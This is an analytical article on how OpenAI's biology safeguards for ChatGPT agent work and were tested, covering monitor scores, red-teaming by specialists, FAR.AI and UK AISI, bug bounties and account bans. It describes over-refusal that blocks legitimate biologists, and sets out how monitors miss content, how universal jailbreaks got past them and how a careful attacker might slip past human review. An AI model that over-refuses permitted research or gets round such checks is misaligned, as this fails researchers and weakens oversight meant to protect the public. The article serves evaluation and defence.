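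The drawback is that the reasoning monitor never checks content that the classifier misses. A false alarm from the classifier takes only some time and computing power, because the reasoning monitor can still clear the message. It therefore makes sense to set the classifier to pass on anything that might be biology. The repeated scans also help, since an answer may be recognisable as biology even if the question wasn't.

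OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), published on 29 October, gives more detail on the second tier. The post introduces two models that anyone can download and use to sort content under their own policy. OpenAI based them on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. For biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then has Safety Reasoner sort the content they select under a detailed taxonomy. The post lists ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 among the systems that use Safety Reasoner.

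OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content according to policies, rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it makes a decision, so OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain an ordinary classifier. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and plenty of computing power for the checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. A biology question that Safety Reasoner blocks in the first week after a launch may therefore go through later, even if the question and the agent are the same.

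This kind of monitoring can take a lot of computing power, even for a company that uses small classifiers to limit what the larger model reads. In some launches in 2025, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI doesn't name those launches, and the figure covers safety reasoning in general, so it doesn't show how much the agent's biology monitor uses.

The extra computation doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model had to apply several content policies at once and was counted as correct only if it got every one right. Safety Reasoner did this 52.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model. This strict scoring understates how accurately both models apply individual policies. For example,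 a model that was right 88% of the time on each of five independent policies would score about 53%. The test covered general moderation, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy on biology.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the downloadable models. It recommends the reasoning approach when examples are scarce, the rules change quickly, or the subject is too subtle for a small classifier. Biological weapons suit that approach well, since collecting tens of thousands of realistic examples would be risky and few developers could do it.

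### What the user may see before a block

A chatbot can hold back its answer until the monitor has finished, but this is harder for an agent that works in view of its user. ChatGPT agent narrates its actions on screen so that the user can correct it, take over the browser or stop the task. The narration protects users if the agent misreads an instruction or is misled by a malicious web page, but it is also another way for them to receive biological information.

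OpenAI acknowledges a remaining risk that disallowed information might briefly appear in the agent's visible trajectory (the running display of its steps) or in a summary of its chain of thought, even if the system then blocks the final answer. OpenAI says such summaries are unlikely to be detailed and actionable enough to cause harm, and it considers the risk sufficiently minimised.

The reply is plausible for summaries, since a sentence about what the agent is looking up leaves out most of what it finds. It is less convincing for the agent's steps in the browser and terminal, which the display can also include. Much of that material would already be public, but finding the right source can be a large part of the work, and SecureBio found the agent better than o3 at that part. The short display time offers little protection, because a person can read a sentence in a few seconds. OpenAI published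 no figures on how often blocked material appeared this way or how detailed it was, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind its judgment that the risk is limited.

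## How ChatGPT agent's monitors scored in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published both precision and recall for ChatGPT agent's monitors, which it had not done for o3's monitor. It tested the two tiers separately, on different material.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell biology from everything else | Tell weaponization and dual-use content that gives real help from other biology |
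| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

The topical classifier missed 4% of the biology in its test, and about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't biology. The reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous examples, and just over a third of what it flagged was harmless.

OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers but doesn't define the term. It presumably means how often the software runs without a technical fault. It can't mean accuracy, given the other scores.

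### What the test sets contained

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and answers chosen to represent everyday traffic. Each had a "synthetic" label saying whether it was about biology, which probably means another model did the labelling. If so, the 0.960 score measures agreement with that model, and any mistakes the classifier shares with it would count as correct.

The score also reflects OpenAI's choice of threshold for the classifier, which it set so that recall would be at least 0.95. A lower threshold would have caught more biology content but raised more false alarms. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose 0.95.

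OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and "cross calibrated" their labels, presumably by comparing them so that everyone applied the same standard. OpenAI didn't report how often the experts disagreed. That could matter a lot on borderline cases, where the monitor can be marked wrong for a classification that some experts would accept.

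OpenAI also didn't report the size of the set. The 95% confidence interval around 83.8% would be about 75% to 90% if the set had 100 dangerous examples, and about 81% to 86% if it had 1,000.

OpenAI also did not give separate scores for the jailbreaks and the borderline cases, so it is hard to judge how serious the misses were. Most of the misses could have been borderline answers that were slightly too detailed, or they could have been jailbreaks that people had already used, which would mean the monitor still had a known weakness.

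### How often the agent answered safely by itself

OpenAI separately measured how well the agent's training worked without the monitors. It counted a response as safe if the agent refused or answered a dual-use question in terms too general to act on.

One set of prompts came from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who had tried to get forbidden biological content from the agent. The other resembled real traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly dual-use and weaponization requests. OpenAI compared the agent with o4-mini and later added o3's scores on the same two sets in the GPT-5 system card.

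| | o4-mini | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from expert red teamers | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.879 |
| Filtered production prompts | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.969 |

The agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts, compared with 17.1% for o3. On the filtered production prompts, the rate was 3.1% for the agent and 10.1% for o3. OpenAI didn't specify whether it had used any of the same prompts in training, which would make the agent seem safer than it is.

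OpenAI says the other safeguards are needed for the remaining 12.1% and 3.1%. These percentages are not estimates of how often the agent gives dangerous answers in ordinary use, because hardly anyone sends it prompts like the ones in the tests.

### Why 83.8% after 98.7% is not a decline

Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported a recall of 98.7% for the monitor on o3 and o4-mini. The gap between the two figures could come entirely from how OpenAI chose the examples, so it does not necessarily mean that the newer monitor was worse.

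Suppose a monitor catches 980 of 1,000 dangerous conversations. Its developer improves it, then builds a test from the 20 that the old version missed. The old version would score 0% on this test. If the new version catches 16 of the 20, its recall on the test is 80%. If it also still catches the original 980, its recall on all 1,000 is 99.6%, so the developer could truthfully report either figure.

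OpenAI's hard set was only partly made up of old misses, but the effect is of the same kind. The borderline cases would also have lowered the score, since they are harder to classify. The earlier test instead used all 309 conversations that the red teamers had flagged as unsafe, presumably including many that were easy to recognise.

The two tests may also have counted different things. OpenAI counted whole conversations for o3, but it describes the agent's examples as "prompts and generations", which suggests shorter texts that gave the monitors fewer chances to catch each one. Red teamers decided what was dangerous in the o3 test, while biology experts did so in the agent's.

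These results don't prove that the newer monitor was better, and OpenAI didn't publish scores for both monitors on the same set. If the missed jailbreaks made up more than 16.2% of the dangerous examples, the new monitor must have caught at least some that its predecessor had missed. But OpenAI didn't say what share they made up or which version of the monitor had missed them.

### What the layers add up to

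OpenAI encourages readers to think of these scores as combining into a single figure for the whole system when it writes that anyone seeking hazardous content would need to bypass the model's refusals "and all layers of system protection".

That phrase makes the two monitors sound like two separate obstacles. The reasoning monitor only examines content that the topical classifier passes on, so at any one check it is enough to get past either of them. For dangerous content to be caught, both have to work:

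0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

Together they would catch about 80% and miss about 20%, which is worse than the reasoning monitor would do alone.

The refusals, by contrast, are a separate obstacle. If the agent gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts and the monitors miss about 20% of those answers, the share that reaches the user is:

0.121 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.024

So about 2.4% of the prompts would produce an unsafe answer that the user could read. The same method gives about 0.6% for the filtered production prompts.

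These calculations show how layers can help, but they are not valid estimates of how well OpenAI's system worked, because each input comes from a different set of examples. The 0.960 comes from biology in everyday traffic, which presumably includes many homework and health questions. A weapons question might be easier to recognise as biology than a question about diet, or harder if the user has disguised it. The 0.838 comes from a set chosen to be difficult, so it may well be too low for the agent's typical unsafe answer.

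The calculation also assumes that the refusals and the monitors fail independently. This is doubtful because the agent and the reasoning monitor are both language models and use the same taxonomy, so an ambiguity in the taxonomy could cause errors in both.

The calculation requires the monitors' recall on the particular unsafe answers the agent gave. If they caught 99% of those, about 0.1% of the red teamers' prompts would get a readable unsafe answer, and if they caught half, about 6% would. The published scores are compatible with either. The monitors check each turn repeatedly, so they have more than one chance to catch a problem, but a disguise that works at one check may work at the next.

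There is some evidence that a model's refusals and its monitor can fail together. OpenAI used the same monitor models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports in GPT-5's system card that the UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals. The monitor flagged the content that most of them produced, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards.

AI Lab Watch sensibly treats the agent's 88%, 97% and 84% as results on separate test sets. It concludes that the training and the monitor are "moderately robust", but adds that sophisticated users may well be better at getting around them. To get a figure for the whole system, OpenAI would have to run one set of prompts through all the layers together and count the unsafe answers.

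### When dangerous conversations are rare

The reasoning monitor's precision in OpenAI's tests was 0.647, meaning that about two in three of the conversations it flagged were dangerous. The share is almost certainly far lower among the people it blocks in production, where dangerous conversations are much rarer.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a benchmark for how well models refuse dangerous requests without blocking safe ones, describes the vast amount of AI use in biology as legitimate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that, since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. That count presumably covers only the users OpenAI noticed, and it includes people who asked about poisons.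 Still, hundreds of people in a year is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

Suppose that people have 1,000,000 conversations about biology with the agent and that 20 are dangerous. Suppose too that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and only the recall of 83.8% comes from OpenAI's test. The monitor would then catch about 17 of the 20 dangerous conversations:

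20 × 0.838 ≈ 17

It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones:

999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Its precision would be 17 out of roughly 10,017, or about 0.2%. For every dangerous conversation it caught, it would flag nearly 600 harmless ones. The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Dangerous ones caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
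| 10% | 17 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 17 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 17 | 10 | 63% |

To keep roughly the precision it had in the test, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

OpenAI's published scores can't replace the invented 1% false-alarm rate because OpenAI didn't report how many harmless examples the test included. The scores imply that for every 100 dangerous examples, the monitor caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate would be about 46% if the test had 100 harmless examples for every 100 dangerous ones, and about 4.6% if it had 1,000.

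Even the true false-alarm rate on the test set would probably overestimate the rate in everyday use. At least some of the harmless examples were low-risk answers chosen because they were borderline, while most real biology questions are clearly harmless. A monitor that often wrongly flags borderline virology answers might almost never block a question about photosynthesis. Fewer false alarms would raise precision in production, but precision would probably still be very low because dangerous conversations are so rare.

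A monitor with low precision can still be a good one. Blocking 600 harmless conversations to stop one that could help kill thousands of people might be reasonable, particularly if most of the people blocked by mistake can rephrase and carry on. But low precision makes a flag weak evidence about the person who triggered it. In its help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI now tells users that a safety-check notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation of its policies.

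### What false alarms cost biologists

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who has five harmless biology conversations every working day would be blocked about once a month. A virologist would probably be blocked more often, because more of her questions resemble dangerous ones.

She would also lose answers that the monitor had classified correctly, since the high-risk category includes some vaccine and drug research. Suppose that the million conversations also include 2,000 in which legitimate scientists get detailed help with such research. If the monitor catches 83.8% of those too, it blocks about 1,700. OpenAI's test would count each one as a success, raising the monitor's precision, although none of the scientists had bad intentions. The published precision therefore understates how much the monitor would hinder researchers, even before accounting for how rare attackers are.

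In a note under the scores, OpenAI says it aimed for high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. Elsewhere in the card, it acknowledges that experts disagree about where to draw the line on dual-use research. It considers the risk from this disagreement small, partly because its conservative policy is more likely to lead to too many refusals than too few.

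The expert red teamers reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed unnecessarily conservative in safe biological conversations. Their task was to break the safeguards, so the count doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also didn't separate refusals by the agent from blocks by the monitors.

Users of newer products have complained about the same thing. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reports frequent blocks since GPT-5.6, even when debugging code or summarising papers. In another post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher says a basic question about how cells change during a viral infection was blocked, and blames a filter that reacts to words such as "virus". People rarely post about questions that go through,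 so these complaints don't show how common the problem is. The researcher is also guessing at the cause, since a reasoning monitor is supposed to look beyond single words.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, however, offers broader evidence that safeguards can react to wording. It tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, and found significant refusal rates on routine tasks, while leading models failed to recognise many concealed threats. LatchBio attributes both problems to refusals that depend on the surface language of a request rather than the underlying biology. The benchmark didn't isolate OpenAI's monitors, but its results suggest that a system which blocks a lot of harmless work may still miss many dangerous requests.

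According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because they didn't want to block health researchers. The help article suggests that blocked users try a narrower request without unnecessary procedural detail, which is little use to a scientist who needs that detail. Users can contact support if clearly harmless requests keep being blocked.

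The trusted access programme planned for the agent would give approved customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, while the system would still block help with weapons. Before granting access, OpenAI considers the applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. An established laboratory can meet these conditions more easily than someone working alone, and the Codex user complains that the programme seems to be open only in the United States or hard for individuals to join.

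## What human testers found in ChatGPT agent's safeguards

The monitors were scored on fixed sets of examples, so the scores don't measure what happens when someone notices a block and tries something else. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also let biosafety specialists, a research organisation and two government institutes look for ways around the safeguards in working versions of the system. In a separate study, people with no background in biology tried to learn dangerous material from the agent. After the release, OpenAI began offering money for jailbreaks.

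### Sixteen biosafety specialists

OpenAI recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. Each had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had already red-teamed OpenAI's reasoning models for biosafety. They used a pre-release version of the agent's web interface that included the model's refusal training and early versions of the monitors. The monitors presumably blocked some of their attempts, so they could change their approach after a failure, as a real attacker would. The testers who worked on o3 had probably faced no blocks from its monitor.

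Each tester picked a rubric for scoring content that would help with one of the paths to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model, and tried to score as high as possible. Testers submitted one or more conversations when they thought that, taken together, they were unsafe. A subject expert then guided the scoring. Scoring conversations together improves on the o3 test, because answers that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

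The group made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Sixteen of the 179, or about 9%, came with rubrics that exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either patched each one by changing moderation or the product, or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

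OpenAI didn't report how many of the 16 it patched and how many it allowed. If it patched nearly all of them, testers found more than a dozen failures in the safeguards. If it allowed nearly all of them, its policy permits content that exceeds its risk thresholds, which would be a problem with the policy or the thresholds rather than the monitors. There could be an innocent explanation, such as rubrics that gave points for facts found in any textbook, but OpenAI published neither the rubrics nor the thresholds.

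The 16 also can't be turned into a success rate, because OpenAI didn't report how many attempts the testers made or how long they worked. OpenAI's September post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three safeguards campaigns but doesn't divide the hours between them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the specialists attacked the system again after the patches. A second attempt would have shown whether the patches stopped whole types of attack or only the conversations the testers had submitted.

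### FAR.AI and the single point of failure

The research organisation FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. OpenAI doesn't name those models or give success rates, so it's unclear whether the agent was well defended or just better than weak competitors.

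Partial vulnerabilities can still help an attacker, who might combine two that defeat different layers. OpenAI doesn't say which layers each of FAR.AI's three defeated or whether FAR.AI tried to combine them. It also doesn't mention fixing them, although it reports how it dealt with the specialists' 16 submissions and the UK institute's attacks.

OpenAI's summary of this test includes a warning that relying heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use creates a potential single point of failure. The warning appears to be FAR.AI's criticism, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly attribute it. How far it applies depends on whether any monitor reads the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI's list of what the two tiers scan doesn't include reasoning.

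If a monitor does read it, an attack that defeated this check would leave only the scans of messages, tool calls and output. If no monitor reads it, the warning still partly applies, because the same reasoning monitor judges biology content at every scan and a blind spot in that model could affect all of them. In both cases, the system has fewer independent defences than scans.

FAR.AI's own publications add little about the agent. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) covers its next test for OpenAI, in which it got past every real-time safeguard on GPT-5. OpenAI fixed the problem before release. In a later summary of its work, *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI writes that safeguards are improving but "determined misuse remains difficult to prevent".

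### Seven universal attacks in four rounds

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more time and much better access. It began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, at first on o3 with an earlier set of protections. OpenAI reports that over four rounds of testing and patching, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing.

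OpenAI had made preventing universal jailbreaks its main goal, so seven is a substantial number. The attacks also worked on more than one product, which suggests they exploited a weakness their safeguards shared. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the attacks worked on the version of o3 then in public use.

The institute's testers had several advantages over real attackers. They could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' chains of thought, so they could see why a question was blocked and adjust, while an outsider would have to guess. OpenAI also gave them versions of its models with some guardrails removed, switched off certain protections so they could examine others separately, and disabled account bans.

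An outsider would therefore probably have found fewer than seven attacks in the same time. But attackers aren't limited to the months before a launch, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak can pass it to people who couldn't have found it themselves. Giving testers this much access helps uncover flaws, but it makes the count a poor measure of how hard they are to find.

According to the September post, the institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI responded by changing the product, fixing how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. Some reports concerned configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI measures recall on examples it has given to the monitor, so recall can't reveal faults that keep content from reaching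 the monitor.

OpenAI also didn't publish how many of the seven attacks the institute found in each round. A falling count, such as four, two, one and none, would suggest that the testers were running out of ideas, while a rising count would suggest that there were many more attacks to find.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full moderation system, and they set off many flags while developing one. The post concludes that OpenAI's monitoring would likely flag a malicious person who tried this and that OpenAI would eventually ban them.

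That is plausible, but the institute tested with bans disabled, so it couldn't show whether a ban would have come in time. The timing would depend on how many flags the testers triggered and how early, and OpenAI reports neither. OpenAI tested its enforcement process separately, using two days of red-teaming traffic.

The institute itself has published little about these tests. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to OpenAI's post for the rest. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative praises OpenAI's detailed system card and "extensive external red teaming" for their transparency. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing seven successful attacks on its own safeguards. Still, the public has to rely on OpenAI for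 how many attacks there were, how serious they were and whether the patches worked.

### What the US institute reported

OpenAI says it gave early access to prototypes to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, so that CAISI could test the models and monitors with biology questions that OpenAI supplied. The system card doesn't include any results from this work.

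CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT agent, but they concerned computer security. According to OpenAI, the flaws could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

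Those flaws endangered the agent's users rather than helping a user get information about weapons. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, also mentions only security issues and refers readers to the companies' posts. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI got past the biology monitors or how hard it tried.

### Whether novices learned more with the agent

The other campaigns looked for attacks by skilled people. OpenAI also wanted to know whether a pre-release version of the agent would help someone with no relevant experience. OpenAI first tried the method on experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors who had studied STEM subjects but not biology.

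Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and the agent for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete.

| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
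|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the anthrax quiz without the agent and the abrin quiz with it, while the rest did the reverse and a few dropped out. If so, each row of the table compares two different groups.

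OpenAI measured the agent's effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. It chose the number of participants so the study could detect an effect of d = 0.6, which it called large. By the usual convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect were exactly 0.6, an abrin result at least as high as the observed one would occur about 95% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

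A non-significant result wouldn't normally justify that conclusion, since a very small study would usually produce one too. But these p-values are close enough to 1 to be informative. Reversing the test to check whether the effect was below 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, which is borderline evidence against a large effect for abrin and fairly strong evidence against one for anthrax.

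The study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The published intervals allow a rough calculation:

| Topic | Difference with the agent | 95% interval for the difference | Approximate d | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | +5.8 points | −3 to +15 points | 0.26 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Anthrax | −0.9 points | −13 to +11 points | −0.03 | −0.5 to 0.4 |

The abrin result is compatible with no help, but also with a medium effect of 0.5, or about 11 points on the quiz. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a study would need roughly 175 people in each group, about four times as many as OpenAI had. OpenAI doesn't say whether an effect of that size would be acceptable.

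The averages may also hide differences between people. Judging by the intervals, individual scores on the abrin quiz varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. A few participants may have learned a lot from the agent while others wasted their hour on it. This could also be chance, since the anthrax scores varied almost equally with and without the agent. But a few novices who benefit greatly would matter more for safety than the average, and OpenAI didn't publish individual scores.

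The quiz was also quite unlike the attack OpenAI was worried about. Its threat model describes someone who questions the agent for weeks or months, while these participants had an hour. They were contractors, and nothing suggests that they knew how to jailbreak a model. Neither topic was a respiratory virus, the kind of pathogen OpenAI had used to map the route to a weapon. A written quiz also can't test whether someone could do the laboratory work.

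OpenAI acknowledges that the exercise was an imperfect proxy for real conditions and reasonably claims only "some additional reassurance" from it. Later in the system card, however, it relies on the study more heavily. It rates the risk of users collecting harmful information piece by piece, including across several sessions, as low because "novices were unable to gain significant uplift" in the study. But the study used two one-hour quizzes, which are poor evidence about people who return day after day.

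### Rewards for a universal jailbreak

These campaigns ended before or soon after launch, but people could keep looking for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI announced the bounty on the day it released the agent and has since extended it to newer models.

| Announced | Product | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
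| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial successes. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the agent's release, so the bounty could not find flaws before users had access.

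OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same rewards but required participants to succeed "without prompting moderation". Presumably, a jailbreak wouldn't count if the safeguards flagged it, even if the model answered every question. The rule makes sense if OpenAI acts quickly on flags. As written, though, it seems to apply only to the successful run, so participants could trigger any number of flags while developing the prompt, whereas a real attacker would risk a ban at that stage.

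For the third round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

In every round, OpenAI has chosen participants from applicants and people it invited, and has required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement explicitly covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's announcements don't include results from any earlier round, and a winner presumably couldn't publish their own account, so the lack of a public winner doesn't show that the safeguards held. The higher reward doesn't show this either, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, or because someone had and it wanted more people to try. OpenAI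 could publish the number of participants, attempts and payments without revealing how any jailbreak worked.

OpenAI's broader public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), so it doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biology. A separate bounty covers conventional security flaws. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised that bounty's maximum payment for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 in November 2026. That is more than three times the biology reward, so a tester with both sets of skills has a financial reason to look for security flaws instead.

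According to the July announcement, the ongoing biology programme starts with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it will tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so people outside the programme may not learn whether it covers GPT-6 Astra.

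## Human review, account bans and OpenAI's case that the safeguards suffice

A user whose request is blocked by a monitor can still ask again. OpenAI has human reviewers handle such users, and they can close accounts. When it released o3, OpenAI described this work in one sentence, which said it relied on "additional human monitoring" to deal with attackers who adapt. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI made human review part of its formal argument that the product was safe enough to release, so it described the process in more detail and tested some of it.

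### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI scans the agent's conversations for signs that someone is breaking its usage policies. Automated systems pick out suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, examine them. OpenAI bans users it finds trying to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. It also takes measures against people who use several accounts or return after a ban. It doesn't describe these measures, presumably because that would help people evade them.

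OpenAI has since explained more about how it handles violent users in general. In August 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, it wrote that a "small team" reviews conversations from users who plan to harm others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a fuller account. The post mainly concerns shootings and similar attacks, but the rules it describes also forbid weapons development, so biology cases probably follow a similar path:

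1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
3. If OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
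4. In a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A reviewer can therefore use evidence that a check on a single answer would miss, such as forty questions that may each look harmless but all lead towards the same goal. The same history can also clear someone, such as a vaccine researcher whose work keeps triggering the monitor.

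### Why reviewers can act later

The monitor works within a single turn, before the user sees the final answer. A reviewer has to reach the case in a queue, read it and decide, and a ban can't take back anything the user has already read. Human review therefore prevents harm only if the attacker still needs a good deal more help when the ban arrives:

time until the first flag + time until the ban < time until the attacker has enough help

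Suppose an attacker needs 60 days of help and triggers the first flag on day 10. If a reviewer bans the account three days later, the attacker loses the remaining 47 days. But an attacker who can get everything they need over a weekend will finish before a three-day review does, even if their first message triggers a flag.

This is why OpenAI's assumption that an attack would take weeks or months matters so much. The assumption doesn't apply to smaller crimes, since someone who wants to poison a relative may need only one answer. OpenAI's case for releasing the agent doesn't have to cover a single poisoning because it concerns only severe harm, but the company's reviewers still have to deal with such users.

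### Two days of red-team traffic

To test enforcement during the agent's red teaming, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement pipeline of automated systems and human reviewers. Every tester active on those days ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and OpenAI's user operations team reviewed and banned their accounts.

The test showed that the parts of the process worked together, at least on obvious cases. This was useful to check because the UK AI Security Institute had found configuration faults that let harmful content bypass moderation altogether. But full-time testers are easy to catch because they spend hours trying to get forbidden content, so almost everything in their accounts looks suspicious. They also have little reason to hide from reviewers, since a ban does them no harm. A careful attacker might send two risky questions a week among many ordinary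 ones, and stop for a while after a block.

Suppose the queue ranks accounts by how many flags they triggered in the past week. A tester with 40 flags would go to the top. A careful attacker with one flag would look much like a biology student with one false alarm, and there are far more students. At the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier as an example, a million biology conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. One person spending five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours. OpenAI would probably have to let software dismiss most isolated flags, including some from careful attackers.

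OpenAI also doesn't mention any harmless accounts in the test, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers can tell an attacker from a virologist. A team that banned every account in its queue would have done just as well. OpenAI didn't report how many testers were active, whether the reviewers knew they were handling test traffic, or how long the bans took. The missing ban times are the most serious omission, because the argument for human review depends on its speed.

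### Fixing jailbreaks after release

Banning one account doesn't stop a jailbreak from spreading to many other users. To address this, OpenAI has a rapid remediation protocol for finding and fixing weaknesses after release. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks on social media and elsewhere online, in bug bounty submissions and in the agent's own traffic. A team then assesses each one and may reproduce it, confirm that the automated systems missed it and patch those systems. The team can also update the policy and safety tests or decide that the model needs retraining. It regularly reviews the weaknesses found and the fixes made.

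If a jailbreak exploits a gap in the monitor's written policy, OpenAI could fix it quickly by rewriting the policy. A jailbreak that disguises dangerous content so that the monitor doesn't recognise it may be harder to fix. OpenAI set no deadline for fixing either kind.

The protocol works best on jailbreaks that people publish or report. OpenAI has to find private jailbreaks in its own traffic, and one that completely evades the automated checks may leave no flag. OpenAI's description doesn't mention searching old conversations for people who had already used a newly discovered jailbreak. The company may well do this, since a patch alone would leave those people with their accounts and the answers they had obtained.

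### A less restricted agent for vetted researchers

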